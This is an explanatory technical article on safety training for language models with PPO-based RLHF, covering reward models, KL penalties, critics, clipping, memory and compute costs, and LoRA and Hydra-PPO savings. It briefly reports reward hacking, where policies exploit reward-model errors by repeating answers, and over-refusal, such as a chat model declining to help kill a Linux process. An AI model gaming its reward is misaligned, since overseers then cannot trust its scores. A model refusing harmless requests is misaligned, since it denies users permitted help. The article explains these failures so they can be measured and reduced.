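# Safety training on limited hardware: when PPO-based RLHF is out of reach and what the cheaper methods give up

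## What is safety training, and what does PPO do in it?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. It comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet. A pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, online gambling law and plant-variety treaties. A pretrained model also doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Asked how to make poison, it might produce a recipe, a page of crime fiction or a list of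 similar questions, depending on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

The classical remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores highly. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then fit the second model to human preferences, and finally train the first model with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

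### Imitation, then comparison

The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write the responses they would like to see, and the model trains to reproduce them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the labelling work and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. A team that wants the model to refuse some requests includes refusals in the examples. SFT takes little compute and teaches the question-and-answer format well. But it only raises the probability of each next token in the example text, so it cannot mark an answer as bad. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds to avoid.

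That negative signal comes from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. If a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one response lists tools while the other declines, the labeler prefers the refusal. If the prompt comes from someone who has lost the key to their own front door, the labeler prefers the practical answer. In RLHF, the model learns safe behaviour from thousands of judgements like these, so nobody has to write a rule that separates the two cases. Judging two answers is also much easier than writing a good one.

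A reward model turns the judgements into a score. It is usually the SFT model with its final layer replaced, so that it puts out one number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. With equal scores the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

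Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The resulting signal was rough, since labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time and the reward models predicted the preferences of labelers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. The researchers also had to decide what "better" means when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model fitted to the training labels therefore tended to favor helping in the cases that matter most for safety. No reinforcement learning algorithm can correct for that, because it only optimizes the reward model's score.

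Good preference pairs are also expensive. Lambert says open groups could not afford data budgets of \$100,000 to \$1 million, and that many new teams skip human labelling and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

### One prompt through a PPO step

The last stage needs prompts but no human answers; OpenAI used 31,000. It also needs several models at once. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, count four as the minimum:

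| Model | What it supplies | During PPO | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The responses | Trained | SFT model |
| Reference model | Probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | SFT model |
| Reward model | A score for each finished response | Frozen | Trained earlier on preference pairs |
| Critic | A forecast of the reward still to come | Trained | Usually the reward model |

The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model as large as the policy could be unstable.

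The following example uses the prompt "How do I kill a Linux process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. It is a useful test because early chat models often got it wrong. One that Lambert quotes declined to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". The numbers in the example are invented.

The policy, which is the model being trained, generates a response that explains the relevant command. The reward model takes the prompt and response and returns a score of 1.2. PPO needs a reward model because training requires scores for thousands of new responses that no person has rated.

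Next comes the restraint. The reference model reads the same response and computes how probable the original SFT model would have found each token. Subtracting its log-probability from the policy's gives a measure of how far the policy has drifted on this response, say 4. PPO multiplies this by a coefficient $\beta$ and deducts the result. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses for most of its runs, the deduction is 0.2 and the net reward is 1.0. Averaged over prompts and responses, the quantity that the policy trains to maximise is

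$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and increases as their probabilities differ more. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from.

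The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser will exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking. Santacroce and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO on a dataset of technical questions often learned to repeat their answers. Lambert recounts a cleaner demonstration by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. A policy trained against one model kept improving on that model's scores, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over to the other. The right penalty strength depends on the reward model's quality. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowers $\beta$ to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, on the grounds that a better reward model is harder to exploit.

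A net reward of 1.0 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the critic provides a comparison by forecasting, at every token, how much reward is still to come. If it forecast 0.6 at the first token, the response did 0.4 better than expected. This difference is the advantage, and a positive advantage makes the token more likely in future. Halfway through the response, the critic's forecast might have risen to 1.3. If a quarter of the drift penalty is still ahead, the reward to come is 1.2 minus 0.05, or 1.15, so the advantage is −0.15 and that token becomes slightly less likely. One score for the whole response thus becomes a separate signal for each token. Practical implementations usually blend forecasts over several tokens, which is called generalized advantage estimation. Without the critic's forecasts or some other baseline, the updates would still point the right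 way on average, but they would be much noisier.

If the policy had refused, the reward model might have returned −0.8, far below the forecast, and PPO would have made the refusal less likely. On a prompt about poisoning someone, a refusal would score higher than an answer that complied.

Finally PPO changes the policy's weights, and limits how much any one batch can change them. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy generated the response. It then maximises

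$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number, say 0.2. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.20. After one gradient step it has 0.22, a ratio of 1.1, and training continues to raise it. After another it has 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. That is past the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no further push. Tokens with a negative advantage stop contributing once their ratio falls below 0.8. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply and PPO can still correct it. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, after which the policy generates new responses and the cycle begins again.

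This clipping is separate from the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy drifts from the original SFT model over the whole of training. Clipping only limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so without the penalty, many small updates could add up to a very large change.

In OpenAI's tests, labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained with the whole procedure, to those of the imitation-only SFT baseline about 73% of the time. PPO does not account for all of this large gain, because the later stages also brought in tens of thousands of ranked prompts that the SFT model had never trained on. PPO also lowered scores on several public language tests, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

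### Fresh responses and fixed datasets

PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it trains on responses the current model has just generated. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, which may come from people, other models or an older version of the same model. SFT is normally offline, as is the basic form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or critic.

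On-policy training can correct unsafe habits that an offline dataset doesn't cover. Suppose a model has learned to apologize and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. On-policy training generates that response, scores it badly and makes it less likely. An offline dataset that contains only clean refusals and plain compliance never penalizes it directly. On-policy training also tends to change less of the model's existing behavior. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model. In that work, reinforcement learning drifted less because it used on-policy data, and explicit negative feedback made no discernible difference. The study was about forgetting in general, so it gives only an indirect reason to expect safer models.

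These terms are used loosely in practice. Even PPO reuses each batch for a few steps, so the later steps train on responses from a slightly older version of the model. Practitioners also often call preference pairs on-policy when the responses come from a recent version of the model or from a closely related one.

### Measuring whether it worked

Four measures recur in research on safety training. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, disguised or plain, that the model answers harmfully. Safety rate is the share of responses that an evaluation model classifies as safe. Researchers usually report over-refusal as the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Helpfulness is the quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests, often measured as the share that a judge prefers to a baseline model's answers.

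Consider three invented models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The safety rate here covers the harmful prompts only.

| Model | Attack success rate | Safety rate | Over-refusal | Preferred to baseline on harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Discriminates | 8% | 92% | 6% | 53% |

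The first model has a perfect safety record but is useless. A milder version of this problem is harder to spot. If a new training method cuts the third model's attack success rate from 8% to 4% but raises its over-refusal rate from 6% to 25%, the model may just be refusing more often, without having become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A comparison of two training methods therefore needs at least one measure of harmful compliance and one of over-refusal, with the same prompts and judge used for both methods.

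The judge is also a source of error. OpenAI at first asked its labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

A bad score does not show what caused it. Lambert argues that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for the refusals of 2023, since the developers' data guidelines shaped them and system prompts (standing instructions that accompany every conversation) contributed. Likewise, when an algorithm that needs less hardware does worse than PPO, the cause may be the algorithm, the preference data, the reward model, or a smaller base model.

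### What a small team runs into

Memory, computing time and engineering effort all limit a small team that wants to run PPO. Memory is the most immediate limit, because the four models have to be available together and two of them are in training. Santacroce and colleagues put the memory requirement at more than three times that of SFT. The usual response is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, instead. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train and store than the weight matrix it modifies.

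Computing time is a separate constraint. SFT trains on existing text, whereas PPO has to generate each response token by token and run the other three models on it before learning from it. A team with enough memory can still find that each experiment takes too long to repeat.

Engineering effort is harder to quantify. Lambert says reinforcement learning requires a far larger investment in infrastructure than SFT or DPO, and Santacroce and colleagues warn that PPO's results vary with the details of the implementation. Even the cap that most systems put on response length to save time can cause problems. If it regularly cuts answers off mid-sentence, the reward model has to score fragments unlike anything in its training data, and the policy then learns from scores that mean very little.

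## How much memory and computing time does full PPO need?

Full PPO on a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 288 GB of GPU memory, not counting the memory used to process text. Almost nine-tenths of that goes to the policy and the critic, the two models being trained, because a trained parameter takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one.

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights. Most language models store each weight in 2 bytes, using a 16-bit format such as bfloat16, so a frozen 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Training adds a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each update.

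Training also needs a second, more precise copy of the weights. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000001 for its policy, and Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so a step of 0.000001 would leave the weight unchanged after rounding. Mixed-precision training therefore does the heavy calculation in 16 bits but records the updates in a 32-bit master copy, where small steps can accumulate.

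| Stored for each trained parameter | Bytes |
|---|---:|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Li and colleagues use the same count in their own accounting. With model sizes $P$ in billions of parameters, the four models of PPO take

$$M = 16\,(P_{\text{policy}} + P_{\text{critic}}) + 2\,(P_{\text{reference}} + P_{\text{reward}}) \ \text{GB}.$$

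### An 8-billion-parameter example

The table compares PPO with SFT, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) when every model has 8 billion parameters. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that replaces the critic with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The last three columns give the smallest number of GPUs whose combined memory reaches the total. High-end consumer cards have 24 GB, Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre cards usually have 80 GB, and its H200 has 141 GB.

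| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total | 24 GB cards | 80 GB cards | 141 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 288 GB | 12 | 4 | 3 |

These are minimums, and some leave no spare memory. Twelve 24 GB cards have exactly 288 GB in total, so PPO would run out of memory on the first prompt.

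DPO needs 3 GB more memory than a single 141 GB card has, but a team can easily fix this. Because the dataset is fixed, the team can compute the reference model's probabilities before training, save them and unload the model, which brings the total back to 128 GB. This doesn't work for PPO, because its reference model has to score responses that the policy generates during training.

The critic accounts for 128 of PPO's 288 GB. Unloading both frozen models would save only 32 GB, so the critic is the obvious model to remove or shrink. Training software can split each model's weights, gradients and optimizer data across several GPUs. This reduces the memory needed on each GPU but not the total, and it adds data transfer between them. Moving the optimizer data to the computer's main memory frees GPU memory but slows every update.

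### Why published totals differ

Some training software stores gradients in 32 bits, which raises the memory needed for each trained parameter from 16 bytes to 18. PPO then needs 18 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 40 bytes for each parameter of the policy, and DPO needs 18 + 2 = 20. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that means 320 GB for PPO and 160 GB for DPO.

GRPO also needs 20 bytes by this count, with only a policy and a reference model. That total is fair for mathematics or programming, where a short program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Safety training rarely has such a check, because no simple program can decide whether a refusal was appropriate. With a learned reward model of the same size, GRPO needs 22 bytes.

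The same omission can affect estimates of computing time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives GRPO's computation as generating several responses per prompt plus updating the policy, with no term for a learned reward model. A team planning safety training from that formula should add a reward model pass over every response.

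PPO memory totals can also leave out models. Li and colleagues count only the policy and the critic, for a total of 32 bytes per parameter. They trained on mathematics with an automatic answer checker, so they needed no reward model, and they used no KL penalty, so they needed no reference model.

Model sizes affect memory use even more than bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter policy and reference model with a 1-billion-parameter critic and reward model would take 128 + 16 + 16 + 2 = 162 GB, barely more than GRPO with a full-size reward model. This saving has no downside only if the small reward model scores responses, and the small critic predicts rewards, as accurately as large ones would.

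The ratio of PPO's memory use to SFT's also depends on how much of each model is trained. In the example, PPO needs 2.25 times as much memory as SFT, whereas Santacroce and colleagues report more than three times as much. With LoRA, which freezes nearly all the weights, a trained model takes little more memory than a frozen one. PPO then holds four models of similar size while SFT holds one, so the ratio approaches four, even though both totals are far smaller. Hydra-PPO, from the same researchers, saves more memory by letting the models share weights.

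### What a safety constraint adds

All of these totals assume one reward model that scores helpfulness and safety together. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, separates the two. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BSO*, developers train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then use PPO to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on cost. The limit enters the training objective as an adjustable penalty,

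$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost (positive for an unsafe response) and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks once it complies. Take a response with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ its combined score is 0.7, so the policy may well learn to produce more like it. If harmful responses persist and $\lambda$ rises to 4, the score drops to −0.8.

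The multiplier is a single number, so its memory use is negligible. The cost model is a fifth model, and at 8 billion parameters it adds 16 GB, bringing the total to 304 GB.

If the critic predicts the combined score, its target changes whenever $\lambda$ does, even when the policy's responses stay the same. A separate critic for cost avoids this, because the software can combine two stable predictions using the current $\lambda$. But that makes six models, three of them in training, and the added critic's 128 GB brings the total to 432 GB. Six 80 GB cards could store them, leaving 48 GB for everything else.

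Nguyen and colleagues also object that each stage of this pipeline adds its own instabilities and overhead. They have a reason to stress this, since they propose a rival method with no auxiliary models, but the extra memory, at least, follows directly from the number of models.

### Memory for the text itself

The models' weights and optimizer data are a fixed cost. Processing text needs further memory, which grows with the number of tokens.

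During an update, the software has to store intermediate results, called activations, to compute the gradients. Most teams save only one set per layer and recompute the rest. For a model with the layout of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the saved activations take about 0.26 MB per token, or 2 GB for 8,000 tokens. The final layer can take more memory than all the others combined, because it produces a score for each of the roughly 128,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. In 32-bit precision, the scores for 8,000 tokens take another 4 GB. Recomputation also takes time, and Li and colleagues estimate that it increases the arithmetic in an update by a third.

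During generation, the model also stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. This avoids reprocessing the whole text for each new token. In the Llama layout this cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a 1,000-token response takes 0.13 GB, and 128 such responses generated together take about 17 GB. Many systems also run generation in separate, faster software with its own copy of the policy's weights, which adds at least 16 GB.

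Four 80 GB cards have 320 GB in total, 32 GB more than PPO's four models need. The generation copy and the cache for those 128 responses would use up that 32 GB. To save memory, a team can generate fewer responses at a time, clear the cache before the update, or unload idle models, but each of these makes the run slower or the software more complicated.

Li and colleagues measured memory use while training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on eight A100 cards with 80 GB each. At their count of 16 bytes per parameter, the policy and critic came to 128 GB, or 16 GB per card. At its peak, the training software had reserved 32.4 GB per card, about twice that. The total across the eight cards was 259 GB, even with half-size models and no reward or reference model to store.

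### Where the time goes

PPO with a learned reward model takes more than three times as much computation per token as SFT, before counting generation. Running $T$ tokens through a model with $P$ parameters takes about $2PT$ arithmetic operations, and running them through and then updating the weights takes about $6PT$ in total. SFT therefore takes about $6PT$. PPO runs the tokens through each of its four models, which takes $8PT$, and then updates two of them, which takes another $12PT$, for a total of $20PT$. If the team makes four update passes over each batch instead of one, the updates alone take $48PT$. Srivastava and Aggarwal rank PPO-based RLHF as the most complex of the standard methods because it combines all these steps in one loop.

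Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. Producing $T$ tokens also takes about $2PT$ operations, but the model has to produce them one at a time, and the GPU reads all the weights from memory for each one. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so reading 16 GB of weights takes about 8 milliseconds, and a single response of 1,000 tokens takes at least 8 seconds. Generating many responses together is faster overall because the GPU reads the weights once to produce the next token of every response, but each added response needs more cache. A card with little spare memory can hold fewer responses at once, so it generates more slowly.

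Li and colleagues timed a PPO run in which each step used 1,024 responses, eight to each of 128 prompts, with a limit of 5,120 tokens per response. They compared it with their own variant, reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), which freezes a critic that has already learned to predict whether an answer will be correct and uses its prediction as the reward.

| Part of one training step | PPO | RFPO |
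|---|---:|---:|
| Generating responses | 181 s | 176 s |
| Recomputing the policy's token probabilities | 43 s | 42 s |
| Running the critic forward | 38 s | 37 s |
| Updating the policy | 160 s | 156 s |
| Updating the critic | 151 s | None |
| Advantages and copying weights | 6 s | 6 s |
| Whole step | 582 s | 421 s |

The entries are medians, so they don't add up exactly. Generation took 31% of PPO's time but about a tenth of the arithmetic. The critic's update took almost as long as the policy's. Over 300 steps, PPO used 388 GPU-hours, or about two days on the eight cards. RFPO used 281 GPU-hours and averaged 41.1% on four tests of mathematics and science, compared with 41.8% for PPO.

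The 281 hours don't include the time needed to produce the critic. Li and colleagues first ran 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours of training and another 38 of validation. RFPO saves 107 hours per run, so a team that had to do this preparation itself would need nine runs to recover the time. Attributing all of that time to the critic somewhat overstates its share, because the same preparation also produced the policy from which both methods started. Still, a team with time for only one or two full runs would spend more on preparation than RFPO saved. The critic also learned from about 563,000 responses that an answer checker had labeled, and safety training has no equally easy way to get labels.

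The 388 hours also don't carry over directly to safety training. An 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly twice as many hours for the same text, and including the missing reward and reference models would add more. But safety responses can be much shorter than mathematical reasoning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) limited dialogue responses to 256 tokens and used 512 responses per batch by default, so each step generated at most 131,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Li and colleagues processed. A dialogue run of the same number of steps could therefore take far less computing time, even with all four models.

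Shortening the responses in a given task saves computing time but can lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues lowered PPO's limit from 5,120 tokens to 4,096, the computing time for 300 steps fell from 388 to 327 GPU-hours, and average accuracy on two mathematics contests during training fell from 48.3% to 46.6%.

### Why fitting in memory is not enough

PPO collects a batch of responses before it changes the policy. A small team can almost always make the batch fit in memory by shrinking it, which also makes each step faster. But a smaller batch makes each update a worse estimate of what improves the policy. If a model solves 4% of a set of programming problems, a batch of 64 attempts contains two or three successes to learn from, while a batch of 512 contains about twenty.

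Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters. They started with PPO at a batch size of 64, then added, in order, advantage normalization, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They trained CodeLlama-34B, Meta's programming model, on competition problems from APPS and CodeContest, using test cases to determine the reward. For dialogue, they trained the smaller Llama2-7B on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

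| Test | SFT | PPO, batch of 64 | + normalization | + larger batch | + moving reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | 18.0% | 38.1% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview | 10.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, 10 attempts | 0.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| CodeContest, 100 attempts | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
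| CodeContest, 1,000 attempts | 12.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| Dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.718 |

The APPS figures give the share of problems the model solved within five attempts. Small-batch PPO did worse than SFT at every difficulty level, and it solved fewer than half as many introductory problems. On CodeContest, small-batch PPO beat SFT with 10 or 100 attempts per problem but did worse with 1,000.

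Advantage normalization seems to have helped at least as much as the larger batch, which Xu and colleagues credit with the greatest benefit. On introductory APPS problems, normalization recovered 20 percentage points, and the larger batch then added 4. The order may have favored normalization, since it came first, when there was the most lost performance to recover. It also needs the fewest resources of the three changes, with no extra memory and almost no extra time. It probably helped so much here because a correct program earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one earned 0, so the raw advantages could be very large.

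The dialogue result is the closest of these to safety training and is much more encouraging for a small team. PPO with a batch of 64 scored well above SFT, and all three changes together added only 0.012. The score comes from a reward model that Xu and colleagues did not use in training, and it measures general preference, not safety alone. Still, the result suggests that small batches do the most harm when success is rare, as on hard programming problems.

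Gradient accumulation lets a team train with a large batch without a large GPU. The software can process 512 responses in groups of eight, add up the gradients, and change the weights once at the end. This uses about as much memory for activations as a batch of eight, but the team still has to generate and process all 512 responses before every update, so each update takes longer than it would with a batch of eight.

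Reusing each batch for several updates would recover some of that time, and PPO's clipping is meant to make such reuse safer. However, Li and colleagues found that reuse often failed on long mathematical reasoning. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as a failure if the randomness of the policy's outputs collapsed or grew out of control. Of the 29 runs that made more than one update per batch, 23 failed. Of the 45 that made a single update, 8 failed, all with 256 or 512 responses per batch. None of the 25 single-update runs with 1,024 responses per batch failed.

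This was a review of past experiments rather than a controlled test, and the runs also differed in starting model, response length and reward. Xu and colleagues split each batch of 512 into four smaller updates and got good results, but their responses were much shorter and they used a KL penalty, which Li and colleagues did not. A team working on short safety dialogues may therefore be able to reuse its batches, but it would have to run PPO more than once to find out, which it can't do if its budget covers only one run.

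## Can PPO be made to fit by training only small adapters?

Training only LoRA adapters cuts the memory for PPO's four 8-billion-parameter models from 288 GB to about 65 GB, which fits on one 80 GB card. If the four models also share one set of frozen weights, the total drops to about 17 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card with a little room left for text.

LoRA replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

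$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where $r$ is the rank. The factor $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Together, $A$ and $B$ have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. One of the largest matrices in Llama 3.1 8B is 14,336 × 4,096 and has 58.7 million weights. Its rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) parameters, or about 295,000.

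Each of the model's 32 layers has seven matrices that can take an adapter. Together they need 2.6 million adapter parameters for every unit of rank. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, one full set of adapters comes to:

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Share of the model | Memory in training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 0.03% | 0.04 GB |
| 16 | 42 million | 0.5% | 0.7 GB |
| 128 | 336 million | 4.2% | 5.4 GB |

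PPO trains two sets of adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic. At rank 16, they add 1.3 GB to the 64 GB that four frozen models take up.

LoRA also speeds up the updates, but not generation. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calculates that an update takes slightly more than two-thirds of the usual arithmetic, because the software never computes a gradient for $W$. By the previous section's count, that lowers PPO's arithmetic from $20PT$ to about $16PT$.

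### Four roles from one set of weights

Matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the policy is initially identical to the SFT model. Leaving out the $BA$ term later in training recovers the SFT model exactly, so PPO needs no separate reference model. Santacroce and colleagues call this Dynamic LoRA. They also apply it to the critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model and becomes the reward model again when its adapter is off. Together, these changes reduce the number of full models in memory from four to two.

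Getting down to one set of base weights takes a further step, because the SFT model and the reward model normally have different weights. Before PPO begins, Hydra-PPO therefore trains a single model with two output layers, one to predict the next token and one to score the response. The training loss is the usual imitation loss on the better response plus 0.1 times the pairwise loss on the two responses' scores.

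*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes another method, which keeps an ordinary SFT model as the base and trains the reward model as a third set of adapters with its own output layer.

| Role | Hydra-PPO | Three adapter sets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Base + policy adapter | Base + policy adapter |
| Reference model | Base alone | Base alone |
| Reward model | Base alone, scoring layer | Base + frozen reward adapter, scoring layer |
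| Critic | Base + critic adapter | Base + critic adapter |

Hydra-PPO also saves some time, because one pass with the adapters off gives both the reference probabilities and the reward. But its first stage needs a preference pair for every example, so a team with a collection of good refusals would have to find or generate a worse response for each one. The three-adapter version works with any SFT dataset, and its extra frozen adapter takes only 0.1 GB at rank 16.

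For the 8-billion-parameter example, the models need this much memory before any text:

| Arrangement | Full models in memory | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full PPO | 4 | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| LoRA, four separate models | 4 | 65 GB | 75 GB |
| LoRA, reference and reward model recovered | 2 | 33 GB | 43 GB |
| LoRA, one shared base | 1 | 17 GB | 27 GB |
| LoRA, one shared base in 4 bits | 1 | 7 GB | 17 GB |

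Kutalev and Markoff used the three-adapter arrangement to run PPO on models with 7 billion and 29 billion parameters on a cluster of A100 cards. Full PPO on the larger model would need more than 1,000 GB of memory by the same count, while one shared base takes 58 GB. They found no significant difference in quality between a reward model trained with rank-128 adapters and one trained in full.

PPO was still unstable even after the models fit in memory. Kutalev and Markoff first tried rescaling the reward scores with a moving average, but training often diverged suddenly. Normalizing the advantages in each batch worked much better until the reward stopped rising. After that, normalization kept the updates as large as before while their direction became close to random, and the model slowly got worse. The researchers had to stop training early or lower the learning rate.

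### The Llama 7B measurements

In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues measured the savings on Llama 7B, an early Meta model. They used a machine with eight 80 GB A100 cards, rank-128 adapters and sequences of 800 tokens. The figures are per card.

| Method | Batch | Model | Activations | Total | Time per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 112 GB | 101 GB | 220 GB | Not run |
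| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53 GB | 13 GB | 68 GB | 18.8 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 16 GB | 53 GB | 71 GB | 6.5 s |
| Hydra-PPO, policy and critic sharing one adapter set | 4 | 14 GB | 51 GB | 68 GB | 5.0 s |

Hydra-PPO's total memory use is slightly higher than LoRA-PPO's because the researchers used the memory they had saved to run a larger batch. Processing four responses at a time cut the time per response by 65%. Nearly all of that reduction came from generation and scoring, while the update took about as long as before.

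Full PPO did not fit on their machine, so they ran it on OPT 1.3B, a smaller Meta model, and scaled up the result to estimate 220 GB. The estimate for the models is plausible, since counting bytes gives roughly 100 GB per card when the software splits the optimizer data eight ways. The activation estimate is less certain because it is eight times what LoRA-PPO used for sequences of the same length.

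A team with a single card can't split the optimizer data across several cards. At rank 128, it would therefore need about 7 GB more than the table lists for LoRA-PPO or Hydra-PPO, and the total would nearly fill an 80 GB card.

The researchers had GPT-4 judge the quality of each method's answers against every other method's, so a score of 50 is average for the group.

| Method | Llama 7B, four datasets | OPT 1.3B, two datasets |
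|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Hydra's first stage only | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Hydra-PPO, policy and critic sharing one adapter set | 46.5 | 47.5 |

On Llama 7B, LoRA-PPO's small lead over SFT comes entirely from a summarization dataset, where it scored 55.5 and SFT scored 46.0. On the other three datasets, it averaged 49.1 and SFT averaged 49.4. Hydra-PPO improved on its own first stage on all four datasets. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that Hydra-PPO's combined first stage produced a better reward model. If so, its lead over LoRA-PPO comes partly from the reward model and is weak evidence about the adapters.

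The order reversed on OPT 1.3B, where LoRA-PPO beat Hydra-PPO by more than 4 points. The gap came from Hydra's first stage, before PPO, which scored 5.6 points below ordinary SFT. PPO then added 8.8 points for Hydra-PPO and 7.5 for LoRA-PPO. The researchers suspect that a model this small lacks the capacity to learn language and scoring together. At that size, a separate reward adapter looks like the safer choice.

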